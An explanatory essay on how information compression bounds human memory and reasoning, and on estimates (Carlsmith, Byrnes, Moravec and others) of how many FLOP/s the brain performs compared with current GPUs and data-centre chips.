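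The standard proof uses a codebook, a long list of possible descriptions of a whole batch. An encoder picks one that is close enough to the real batch. At one bit per apple, the codebook for a batch of n apples needs about 2ⁿ descriptions. For 100 apples that is about 10³⁰, which no computer could search entry by entry.

The obvious method is not much worse, though. According to the formula, a distortion of 0.363σ² requires at least 0.73 bits per apple, so the method wastes only about a quarter of a bit per apple. In this case, compressing the data well takes little computation, and a lot is needed only to compress it perfectly.

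### What people lose

The best-known limit on human memory comes from the psychologist George Miller, who put the span of immediate memory at around seven items in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is closer to four if people can't rehearse or group the items. These limits apply to working memory, which keeps information ready for use over a few seconds. Information can be lost very quickly. *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory* (Sims, Jacobs and Knill, 2012) describes a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people arrays of letters or digits. They could report only four or five, although he found that nearly all the items had been available to them for a moment.

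Miller realised that the limit doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bits. Seven decimal digits carry 23 bits, while seven words from a list of a thousand carry 70, and people can remember either. He concluded that people store chunks, units they already know. One man who had learned to recode groups of binary digits as single numbers could repeat 40 binary digits without a mistake.

This makes working memory a poor guide to the size of the whole system. Four words from a vocabulary of 40,000 take only 4 × 15.3 ≈ 61 bits to specify. But they are useful only to someone who knows what they mean, and Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that the meanings of that vocabulary take about 12 million bits. A program with an equally small working memory would still need the long-term memory as well. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* starts from a similar contrast between the handful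 of line lengths people can identify perfectly and the thousands of letters and words they can identify.

People are often unaware of what they have missed. In a 1998 study by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions. Two men then carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different experimenter took the first one's place behind it. About half of the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing. Psychologists call this change blindness. The result doesn't prove that these pedestrians had no memory of the first face, since they might have stored it and never compared it with the second.

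Memory also adds things that never happened. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", but left out the obvious word "sleep". People recalled the missing word about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and about 55 percent in the other. We would expect this kind of error from a memory that saves space by storing the theme of a list and filling in the words later. Bates and Jacobs show that a memory with very few bits minimizes squared error by returning the typical member of a category, whatever the actual item was.

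### Do human errors follow the limit?

The fact that people forget doesn't show that they forget efficiently. Sims and colleagues tested whether they do by asking half of 28 volunteers to remember the angles of coloured arrows and the other half to remember the lengths of lines. Each display contained one, two, four or eight items and lasted half a second. After another half second of blank screen, one item reappeared slightly changed, and the volunteer had to say in which direction. Each volunteer completed 3,584 trials.

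The experiment varied the spread of the arrows' angles, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees on some days and 60 on others. Under the Gaussian formula, a memory with a fixed number of bits R has a distortion of σ² × 2⁻²ᴿ, so its typical error grows in proportion to the spread. With 2 bits for an arrow, the error would be about 4 degrees in the narrow condition and 15 in the wide one. The volunteers made more mistakes in the wide condition, by 3.5 percentage points with a single arrow and 7.4 points with two. Unusual angles might be harder to judge, so Sims and colleagues looked at wide-condition trials whose angles matched those of the narrow condition, and people still did worse on them. Their memories also shifted toward the average value, more strongly when they had more items to remember, as one would expect if they filled gaps with a sensible guess.

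In the model that best fit these experiments, people stored a varying number of items from trial to trial, sometimes many roughly and sometimes a few precisely. The experiments did not support a fixed limit of three or four items.

Sims (2016), in *Rate-distortion theory and human perception*, applied the same mathematics to visual working memory and to absolute identification, in which people learn a label for each of several lines or tones. Bates and Jacobs write that people typically make more mistakes as the number of lines grows, even if they can easily tell any two of the lines apart side by side.

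People also adjust what they keep. Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers drawings of plants with leaves of different widths and angles. When width determined a plant's category, people came to remember width better and angle worse. In another experiment that Bates and Jacobs review, Brady and colleagues paired certain colours more often than chance without telling the participants. People remembered more as the trials went on, but fell back to their starting level when the pairings disappeared. They had evidently learned a shorter code for the common pairs, and their capacity had stayed the same.

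The broadest test is Chris Sims's *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018). If a channel transmits as well as its capacity allows, the strength of confusion between two stimuli should fall exponentially as the penalty for confusing them rises. Sims examined nine published experiments on tastes, colours, loudness, musical timbre, spoken consonants and other stimuli, and found an almost exact exponential curve in each. He had to infer the penalties from the same confusions he wanted to explain, so the fits are weaker evidence than they look.

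Two of his other tests are more convincing. In one, listeners identified consonants through six levels of noise. The theory gives the slope of each curve from the amount of information that gets through, and the measured slopes closely matched. In the other, listeners judged the loudness of tones and lost more points for overestimates than for underestimates. The penalties Sims inferred from their errors were also higher for overestimates.

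The exponential curve may still have another origin. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, derives it from a few properties that any reasonable scale of perception must have, without assuming that the brain compresses anything efficiently. Sims also found the curve in JPEG-compressed photographs. That fits his theory, but it also means we can't infer much from the curve about the machinery that produces it.

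If people do operate near the rate-distortion limit, human sloppiness doesn't leave a lot of room for improvement. The limit applies to every physical system, so a computer that remembers arrows as accurately as a person must store at least as many bits about them. That number is tiny, and a small computer can easily store it.

### Shortcuts as the best use of a limited brain

Reasoning is lossy too. People consider a few possibilities instead of all of them, and they use rules of thumb that sometimes fail. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argued in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) that many of these shortcuts are the best use of limited time and computation. In their method, the researcher defines the problem a person has to solve and lists the available mental operations, with the time and computation each one takes. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances good results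 against the time and computation it uses, and compares that strategy with what people do.

One such strategy, which Edward Vul and colleagues analysed in *One and Done?* (2014), is to decide from very few mental samples. A sample is one imagined outcome, drawn with the probability it has given what the person knows. Bates and Jacobs explain that each sample takes time, so a person who takes fewer samples can respond faster and get more chances to earn a reward.

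Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the left road is quicker. A perfect reasoner always goes left and is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who imagines a single journey, and takes whichever road wins in it, is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. More samples and a majority vote improve the odds slowly. If each sample takes one second, the best number depends on how long it takes to carry out the decision:

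| Samples | Right choices | Right choices per hour, if acting takes 10 seconds | Right choices per hour, if acting takes 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 190 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 65% | 138 | 21.9 |
| 9 | 66% | 125 | 21.8 |

For quick decisions one sample is best, and even for the slow ones there is no point in going beyond about seven.

Relying on a few samples can be dangerous when a rare outcome is very bad. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk for Edge, used the example of Russian roulette. Someone who imagines pulling the trigger, with one bullet in six chambers, will picture surviving five times out of six. To be 99.9 percent sure of picturing at least one death takes 38 samples. (Griffiths said about 51, which would give 99.99 percent.) Sampling each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters solves this problem. If death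 counts as −1,000,000 and survival as +1, the first sample will be a death with a probability of 99.9995 percent. But this method is biased. People who sample this way will overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes, as people in fact do.

When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked Griffiths about people who knowingly eat too much sugar and fat, Griffiths agreed that limited computation doesn't explain every human failing. The analysis can also become circular, because a researcher who is free to choose how much effort thinking takes can make almost any behaviour look optimal. It is persuasive mainly when someone has measured that effort separately.

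Finding an imperfect answer can take far less memory or computation than finding a perfect one. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that every scrambled Rubik's Cube has a solution of at most 20 moves. A table that listed the best next move for each of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements would take about 20 billion gigabytes. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Computers can also avoid the table by searching for a short solution each time, which uses computation instead of memory.

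The cube supports the case for modest hardware, but resource-rational analysis as a whole supports it less than it seems to. If human errors are signs of a badly designed mind, a better program might do the same work with much less computation. If they instead result from using the brain's computation well, there is less waste to remove. A computer might still gain a lot, because its elementary operations differ from the brain's, and the best strategy for slow nerve cells may not be the best for a fast processor. Griffiths expects machines with different limits to have a different kind of intelligence. For instance, he attributes the habit of forming subgoals to limited computation, and a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end.

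### Human concepts and those of language models

If compression made people intelligent, human concepts might be more compact than a machine's. Chen Shani and colleagues tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They used 1,049 words in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had also judged how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They took the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent each word, and used a clustering program to group similar words. Then they scored each set of groups with a measure inspired by rate-distortion theory. The score is the information that a word's identity gives about its group, plus a penalty for how much the members of a group differ, so a lower score means better compression.

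The models' groups matched human categories much better than chance, but the models were poor at reproducing which members people found typical. They also compressed more tightly than people did. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models tend towards statistical compactness, whereas human concepts are less compact because they keep distinctions that are useful in different situations.

The comparison somewhat favours the models. The clustering program makes the members of each group as similar as possible, which is nearly what the score measures, while nobody designed human categories to score well. And a robin matters to a person in ways that a list of numbers derived from text may not capture. Still, the result is a problem for a simple version of the argument, in which people manage with little because they discard the most. On this measure, people discard less than the models,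 which run on much bigger machines than a home computer.

### The cost of choosing what to discard

Some ways of discarding information take very little computation. A person who looks at the road never collects the detail in the shop windows, so the brain doesn't have to process it. JPEG discards by a fixed rule. It converts small blocks of a picture into coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less accurately. This takes only a modest number of operations per pixel because engineers had already decided which patterns people would notice losing. The rule can't adapt to the purpose of the picture, so it will blur a car's number plate as readily as the leaves behind it, even when the picture is needed to identify the car.

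Finding the best rule for a new purpose can be much harder. The exact method for rate-distortion problems assigns a probability to every pair of true and remembered values. With 100 possible apple sizes there are 10,000 pairs, which a computer can handle easily. But a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ forms, so there are about 10⁶⁰ pairs. Bates and Jacobs therefore trained a neural network to find approximate solutions for realistic images. The network can learn to keep the information a particular task requires, but training it takes additional computation.

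Brains may be able to do this with less computation, at least for simple features. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, built a model circuit in which each output cell stands for one possible colour or angle. Cells compete to fire, those that fire more often become easier to excite, and a shared control adjusts the sensitivity of the whole circuit to keep it within its capacity. Together these carry out the standard algorithm for finding the best trade-off between bits and errors. The model reproduced several patterns in human memory, and the researchers confirmed a new prediction in recordings from monkeys. However, the model's input cells already represent how serious each error would be. For colours that is just the distance between two shades, but working out which errors matter in a conversation or a scientific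 problem is a large part of the intellectual work.

*Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) describes how organizing concepts can save work, and how much work it can take to organize them. Suppose that a person can compare only four concepts at a time and has to find one among a million. If the concepts form a hierarchy with four branches at each step, ten steps are enough, because 4¹⁰ is just over a million. That takes about 40 comparisons instead of up to a million. But the hierarchy has to exist first, and its branches have to be informative enough for the person to choose the right one. Aenugu writes the condition as an inequality, in which a new representation of a problem is worthwhile if discovering it and then using it to solve the problem takes less total effort than carrying on as before. One of her examples is logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.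 John Napier worked on his tables for about twenty years, and then anyone with a copy could save hours. Aenugu illustrates her theory with historical examples but hasn't tested it in experiments.

Computer scientists have also proved that approximate reasoning can be hard. If a doctor is considering 100 diseases, and a patient might have any combination of them, a program may have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to calculate the exact probability of one disease from the symptoms. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even a rough answer is hard to compute in general. An answer of 50 percent is never off by more than 50 percentage points, and they proved that guaranteeing anything better for every network of probabilities is NP-hard. A fast way to do it would also give fast methods for thousands of famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most experts believe no such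 methods exist.

Deciding from one sample has the same difficulty. Drawing the sample is easy if a person's imagination already produces outcomes with the right probabilities. But if those probabilities depend on the evidence in a complicated way, the person may be unable to draw even one correct sample.

The usual reply is that real problems are easier than the worst case. Hard networks can encode logical puzzles that no doctor meets, whereas real symptoms tend to have a few likely causes. Dagum and Luby themselves proved in 1997 that a sampling method works quickly when none of the probabilities in the network are extremely close to 0 or 1 and there are only a few pieces of evidence. People also get hard problems wrong, so a program can get them wrong too and still be at human level. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't establish how many operations the ordinary cases require.

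The hardness result isn't much of an argument for large computers either. If a method has to check every combination of diseases, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more diseases in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. When the worst case does occur, both the gaming PC and the data centre fail, and only a method that exploits some regularity in the problem will help.

Such regularities can take a long time to find, but a person can often use them afterwards with little computation. Griffiths suggests that evolution did part of the work in advance, much as engineers train a network on a large dataset before giving it a specific task. Each child still has to learn the rest, because people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. A computer can copy a finished program in seconds, so the search for a good way to discard information would need to succeed only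 once.

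## How many operations does the brain perform?

A computer that could match all of the brain's computation would be powerful enough for human-level AI, given the right program. To estimate how powerful that is, researchers have to express the activity of living cells in FLOP/s, and they disagree about how much of that activity counts as computation. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a real-time simulation of the brain might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if it modelled the average activity of groups of cells, but 10⁴³ if it tracked single molecules.

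Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is one of the most thorough attempts to narrow this down. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any intellectual task a person can, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week about as well as an average reviewer.

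He compares this to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need only 20,000. Likewise, the amounts he gives should be enough, but the minimum could be lower.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it takes to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send each other short electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. Chemical processes inside a neuron affect thought only if they change the signals it sends, so Carlsmith counted signals and left out most of the chemistry.

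His low and high estimates are:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses and the rate of spikes are each uncertain by a factor of 10. The number of FLOP per spike is uncertain by a factor of 100, so it contributes as much to the range as the other two combined. It is also the hardest to determine, because it depends on which of a spike's effects matter for the neuron's task, and nobody knows what task most neurons perform. Researchers could measure the other two with better instruments.

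The average spike rate is lower than many earlier authors assumed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has only enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings may have made the average look too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith still thinks an average of 10 is possible, which would raise his high estimate tenfold.

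In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, so a computer can simulate its effect with one addition, which is one FLOP. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to capture how the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves room for other complications.

This way of counting assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With 1,000 updates a second, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

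A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike in that time. Carlsmith therefore made a separate estimate for firing, based on several standard models:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
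|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, with two equations | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith stops at 10¹⁷ because he considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would agree. Izhikevich's model needs much less computation and can still reproduce firing patterns that the simplest spiking models miss, such as firing that slows during a long stimulus.

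Learning adds to the total because experience changes the strength of synapses. The usual training methods for artificial networks need about twice as much computation to adjust a network as to run it, and the same ratio in the brain would triple the estimate. Some changes in the brain are very slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, but calls it one of his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a cell. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so modelling them could take much more computation.

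The brain has other ways of sending signals, but most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. For instance, a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a chemical that drifts between cells and affects groups of them. Carlsmith doubts that such signals add much to the total. He is less sure about electrical synapses, which connect two cells directly. A model might have to update these every millisecond, in which case they would account for most of the operations unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses.

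Nobody has shown that a model at this level of detail can reproduce the behaviour of even a very simple animal. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but no simulation behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Simulating a network this small takes little computing power, so the main obstacle seems to be that researchers don't know enough about what the neurons do. The same lack of knowledge makes any estimate for the human brain unreliable.

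### From the retina to the whole brain

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computing required to the size of the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres of the optic nerve.

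Moravec assumed that each fibre reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the view. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and he had it repeat the work ten times a second:

10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. His method leaves out individual neurons, which makes it an example of the coarser kind of imitation he described on Edge.

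Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in the light. Scaling from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, because the brain is a thousand to a million times bigger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

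More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith estimates that such a network would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. The retina estimate is at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Much of the gap arises because the networks have to reproduce the exact activity of living cells, while Moravec's program only has to find edges and movement. Carlsmith treats the network figures as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the brain is too low.

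He also made an estimate for the visual cortex, which is easier to follow in Carlsmith's shorter account (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up with them. It makes mistakes that people don't, so Carlsmith multiplied by 100 as a guess at what fully human performance would take, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s.

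The visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith guessed that people use 1 percent of its capacity for recognising images in this way, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain. Then the whole brain comes to:

10¹² ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹² ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Other guesses that he considers reasonable widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls his inputs "very made-up", but he finds it informative that only extreme assumptions produce a result far above 10¹⁷. A result that high requires assuming that the network does a thousandth of the work of 1 percent of the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex.

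### Energy limits and communication

Physics suggests a ceiling on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

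An ordinary FLOP erases bits, and if each one erased 8 bits, the ideal computer could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the multiplication circuits in current chips, the limit would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

These figures would be a firm ceiling only if the brain computed with operations like a computer's. In theory, a machine can do arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, so a FLOP-based copy of it could need more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests. But several experts Carlsmith spoke to were confident that the brain's requirements are far below the limit, and he thinks those requirements are unlikely to exceed it.

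The energy limit can also lead people to make high estimates, if they expect the brain to operate close to it. On Metaculus, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote that he would be surprised if biology hadn't come within a factor of about a hundred of the limit. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes sees no basis for this expectation. He gives the example of a nerve fibre, which uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike from one end to the other, without computing anything.

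Carlsmith's last method is based on communication within the brain. The amount of information that moves around a system may indicate how much computing it can usefully do, because a processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, made a loose estimate that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a data-centre chip that could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If so, the brain's computing might need no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

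The research group AI Impacts reached a much higher figure. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network and estimated that the brain takes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ such steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers could do about 500 to 600 FLOP for every step they could take through a network. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, engineers balance computing and communication to suit a supercomputer's work, and the brain's work may call for a different balance. The two results differ by at least a factor of 100, and Carlsmith hadn't checked either.

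After considering all four methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do anything the brain does. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent. He warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower numbers than their colleagues.

### Does one neuron need a deep network?

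The case for a much higher number rests largely on a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of the electrical behaviour of one large neuron from the cortex. The networks received random signals at 1,278 synapses and had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond.

In the 2020 version of the study, this took a network of seven layers, each with 128 units that processed the results of the layer before. The version published in 2021 reported that five to eight layers were necessary. Carlsmith estimated the computation for the seven-layer network in multiply-and-add steps, each of which takes two FLOP. The factor of 35 is the number of time steps that each unit takes into account:

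First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million steps

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million steps

That is roughly 10 million steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They respond to a chemical signal at the synapse, but the current they let through also depends on the neuron's voltage, and their effects last a relatively long time. After the researchers removed these currents from the model, a network with a single layer of 128 hidden units could imitate it. This is a specific reason to think that simple models leave something out.

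The study by Beniaguev and his colleagues gives much weaker evidence about how many FLOP/s the brain needs. They expected that a smaller network might do as well, and they released their data so that others could look for one. Their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated, so the amount of computation depends a great deal on the method of imitation, even when the neuron and the inputs stay the same. They also required very precise timing. Brains keep working despite noise that shifts the timing of spikes, so much of that precision may be unnecessary for thought.

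An older argument suggests that the shape of a neuron limits its complexity. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, and a branch can do more than pass signals along. It may, for example, respond strongly only when several inputs arrive together. Carlsmith gives a simple example with 1,000 inputs. A neuron without active branches adds up the inputs, at one FLOP each, and then decides whether to fire, which takes 10 FLOP:

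1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Now suppose that ten branches each add up 100 inputs and make a decision of their own, and the body of the cell combines the ten results:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The second neuron can do more interesting things for only 11 percent more computation. Because the dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branches making decisions than there are inputs, so the total can grow by a factor of only about eleven. But this argument doesn't cover a model that has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. In that case, the branches could make the total 100 or 1,000 times higher than an estimate that counts only spikes.

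Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to train a living neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence for high estimates. Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could do it. A network that can predict a neuron's output may have many abilities that the neuron lacks. Similarly, predicting a hurricane's path can take a supercomputer, but no one could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's other work.

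### Simulating a calculator to multiply two numbers

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes makes the same point with a pocket calculator. A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating a calculator's chip transistor by transistor, but then it has to keep track of thousands of transistors and wires, which takes many times more work. Byrnes thinks that a program that imitates neurons one by one is similarly wasteful, and that someone who understood how the brain learns could write a program that needs much less computation.

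Carlsmith shows how large the error can be by applying his mechanistic method to the V100. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock ticks a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

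In December 2025, Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, had a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer tried to copy its behaviour perfectly in software and struggled to make the copy run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs using less exact copies of the console. Some games needed special fixes and the picture wasn't always identical, but they were still recognisably the same games. The perfect copy needed about 120 times the clock speed of the less exact ones.

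These examples explain why imitation can be wasteful, but we can't use them to calculate how wasteful imitating the brain would be. We know what a calculator does because people designed it, but nobody has an equivalent description of what the brain does. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods didn't give them a meaningful account of how it processed information. So even if a large shortcut exists, neuroscientists might not find it soon with their present tools.

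Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in a way that is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of its resources. If he is right, a machine that had to match people at everything would need about as much computation as the brain performs, though less than a needlessly detailed simulation of the brain would need.

Some recordings suggest that neurons duplicate each other's work. A group of thousands of neurons can in principle be active in an enormous number of independent ways, but one analysis found that most of such a group's activity follows only about ten patterns. A program might therefore be able to model the patterns instead of the cells. Carlsmith wrote that he would investigate this first if he had more time. But animals in experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and harder tasks might reveal more patterns.

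Carlsmith doesn't think a program could save much computation by leaving out whole parts of the brain. The cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, but it makes up only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and has perhaps a similarly small share of its synapses. A few people born without a cerebellum are reported to have nearly normal intelligence, but others without one have serious difficulties with movement or thinking.

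Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's multiplication and lowers two of its numbers. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because he traced the higher figure partly to an unexplained number in a talk and partly to a calculation that rounded up several times and gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, because on one plausible account dendrites carry out simple logical steps, which could take even less. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

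He then divides by about 100 to allow for the waste in simulating neurons, which would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, but admits that he is "stating this without justification". His main claim, that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound, doesn't rely on this division. The RTX 4090, the gaming card he had in mind, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Byrnes's estimate that the brain gets only a tenth as much thinking out of each operation as GPT-3 rests on a rough calculation. Suppose that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, a thought would take:

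10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹² FLOP

He estimated that one round of running and adjusting GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. That figure looks too low. Running a network takes about two FLOP per parameter and calculating the adjustments takes about four more, so 175 billion parameters need roughly 10¹² FLOP. That would reduce GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. It's also unclear whether one round produces anything like a human thought, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-3 or the brain is more efficient. At most it suggests that the brain doesn't perform vastly more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful computation.

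### Brain estimates and current chips

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card released in 2025, can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and has 32 gigabytes of memory. The company's B200, a data-centre chip of the same generation, can do about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and has about 180 gigabytes. Both are faster with 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guessed would be precise enough for a synapse. Going by these ratings alone, a computer that matched the brain would need:

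| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | RTX 5090 cards | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's mechanistic method, low end | 10¹³ | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic method, high end | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | 45 |
| Networks that imitate the retina, high end | 10²⁰ | 1 million | 45,000 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 20 million | 900,000 |

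If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, one data-centre chip has enough arithmetic speed for human-level work. A company or a university could easily obtain even 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer could already do 4 × 10¹⁷, though it cost about a billion dollars. A home computer is fast enough only if the true figure is towards the low end of the estimates. Running a seven-layer network for every neuron would take so many data-centre chips that only the largest companies could afford them.

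Memory requirements can greatly increase the number of chips needed. A machine that stored the strength of every synapse might need as much as 59 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 1,800 RTX 5090 cards or about 330 B200 chips, even if a single one could do the arithmetic. When the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the human brain, he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses, so his program had to regenerate all the connections at every step.

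A computer's speed also depends on how fast data reaches the processor. Jacob Cannell has pointed out that graphics chips of about 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory. They reach full speed only if they use each number they fetch about a thousand times. In the brain, each synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched from a separate memory.

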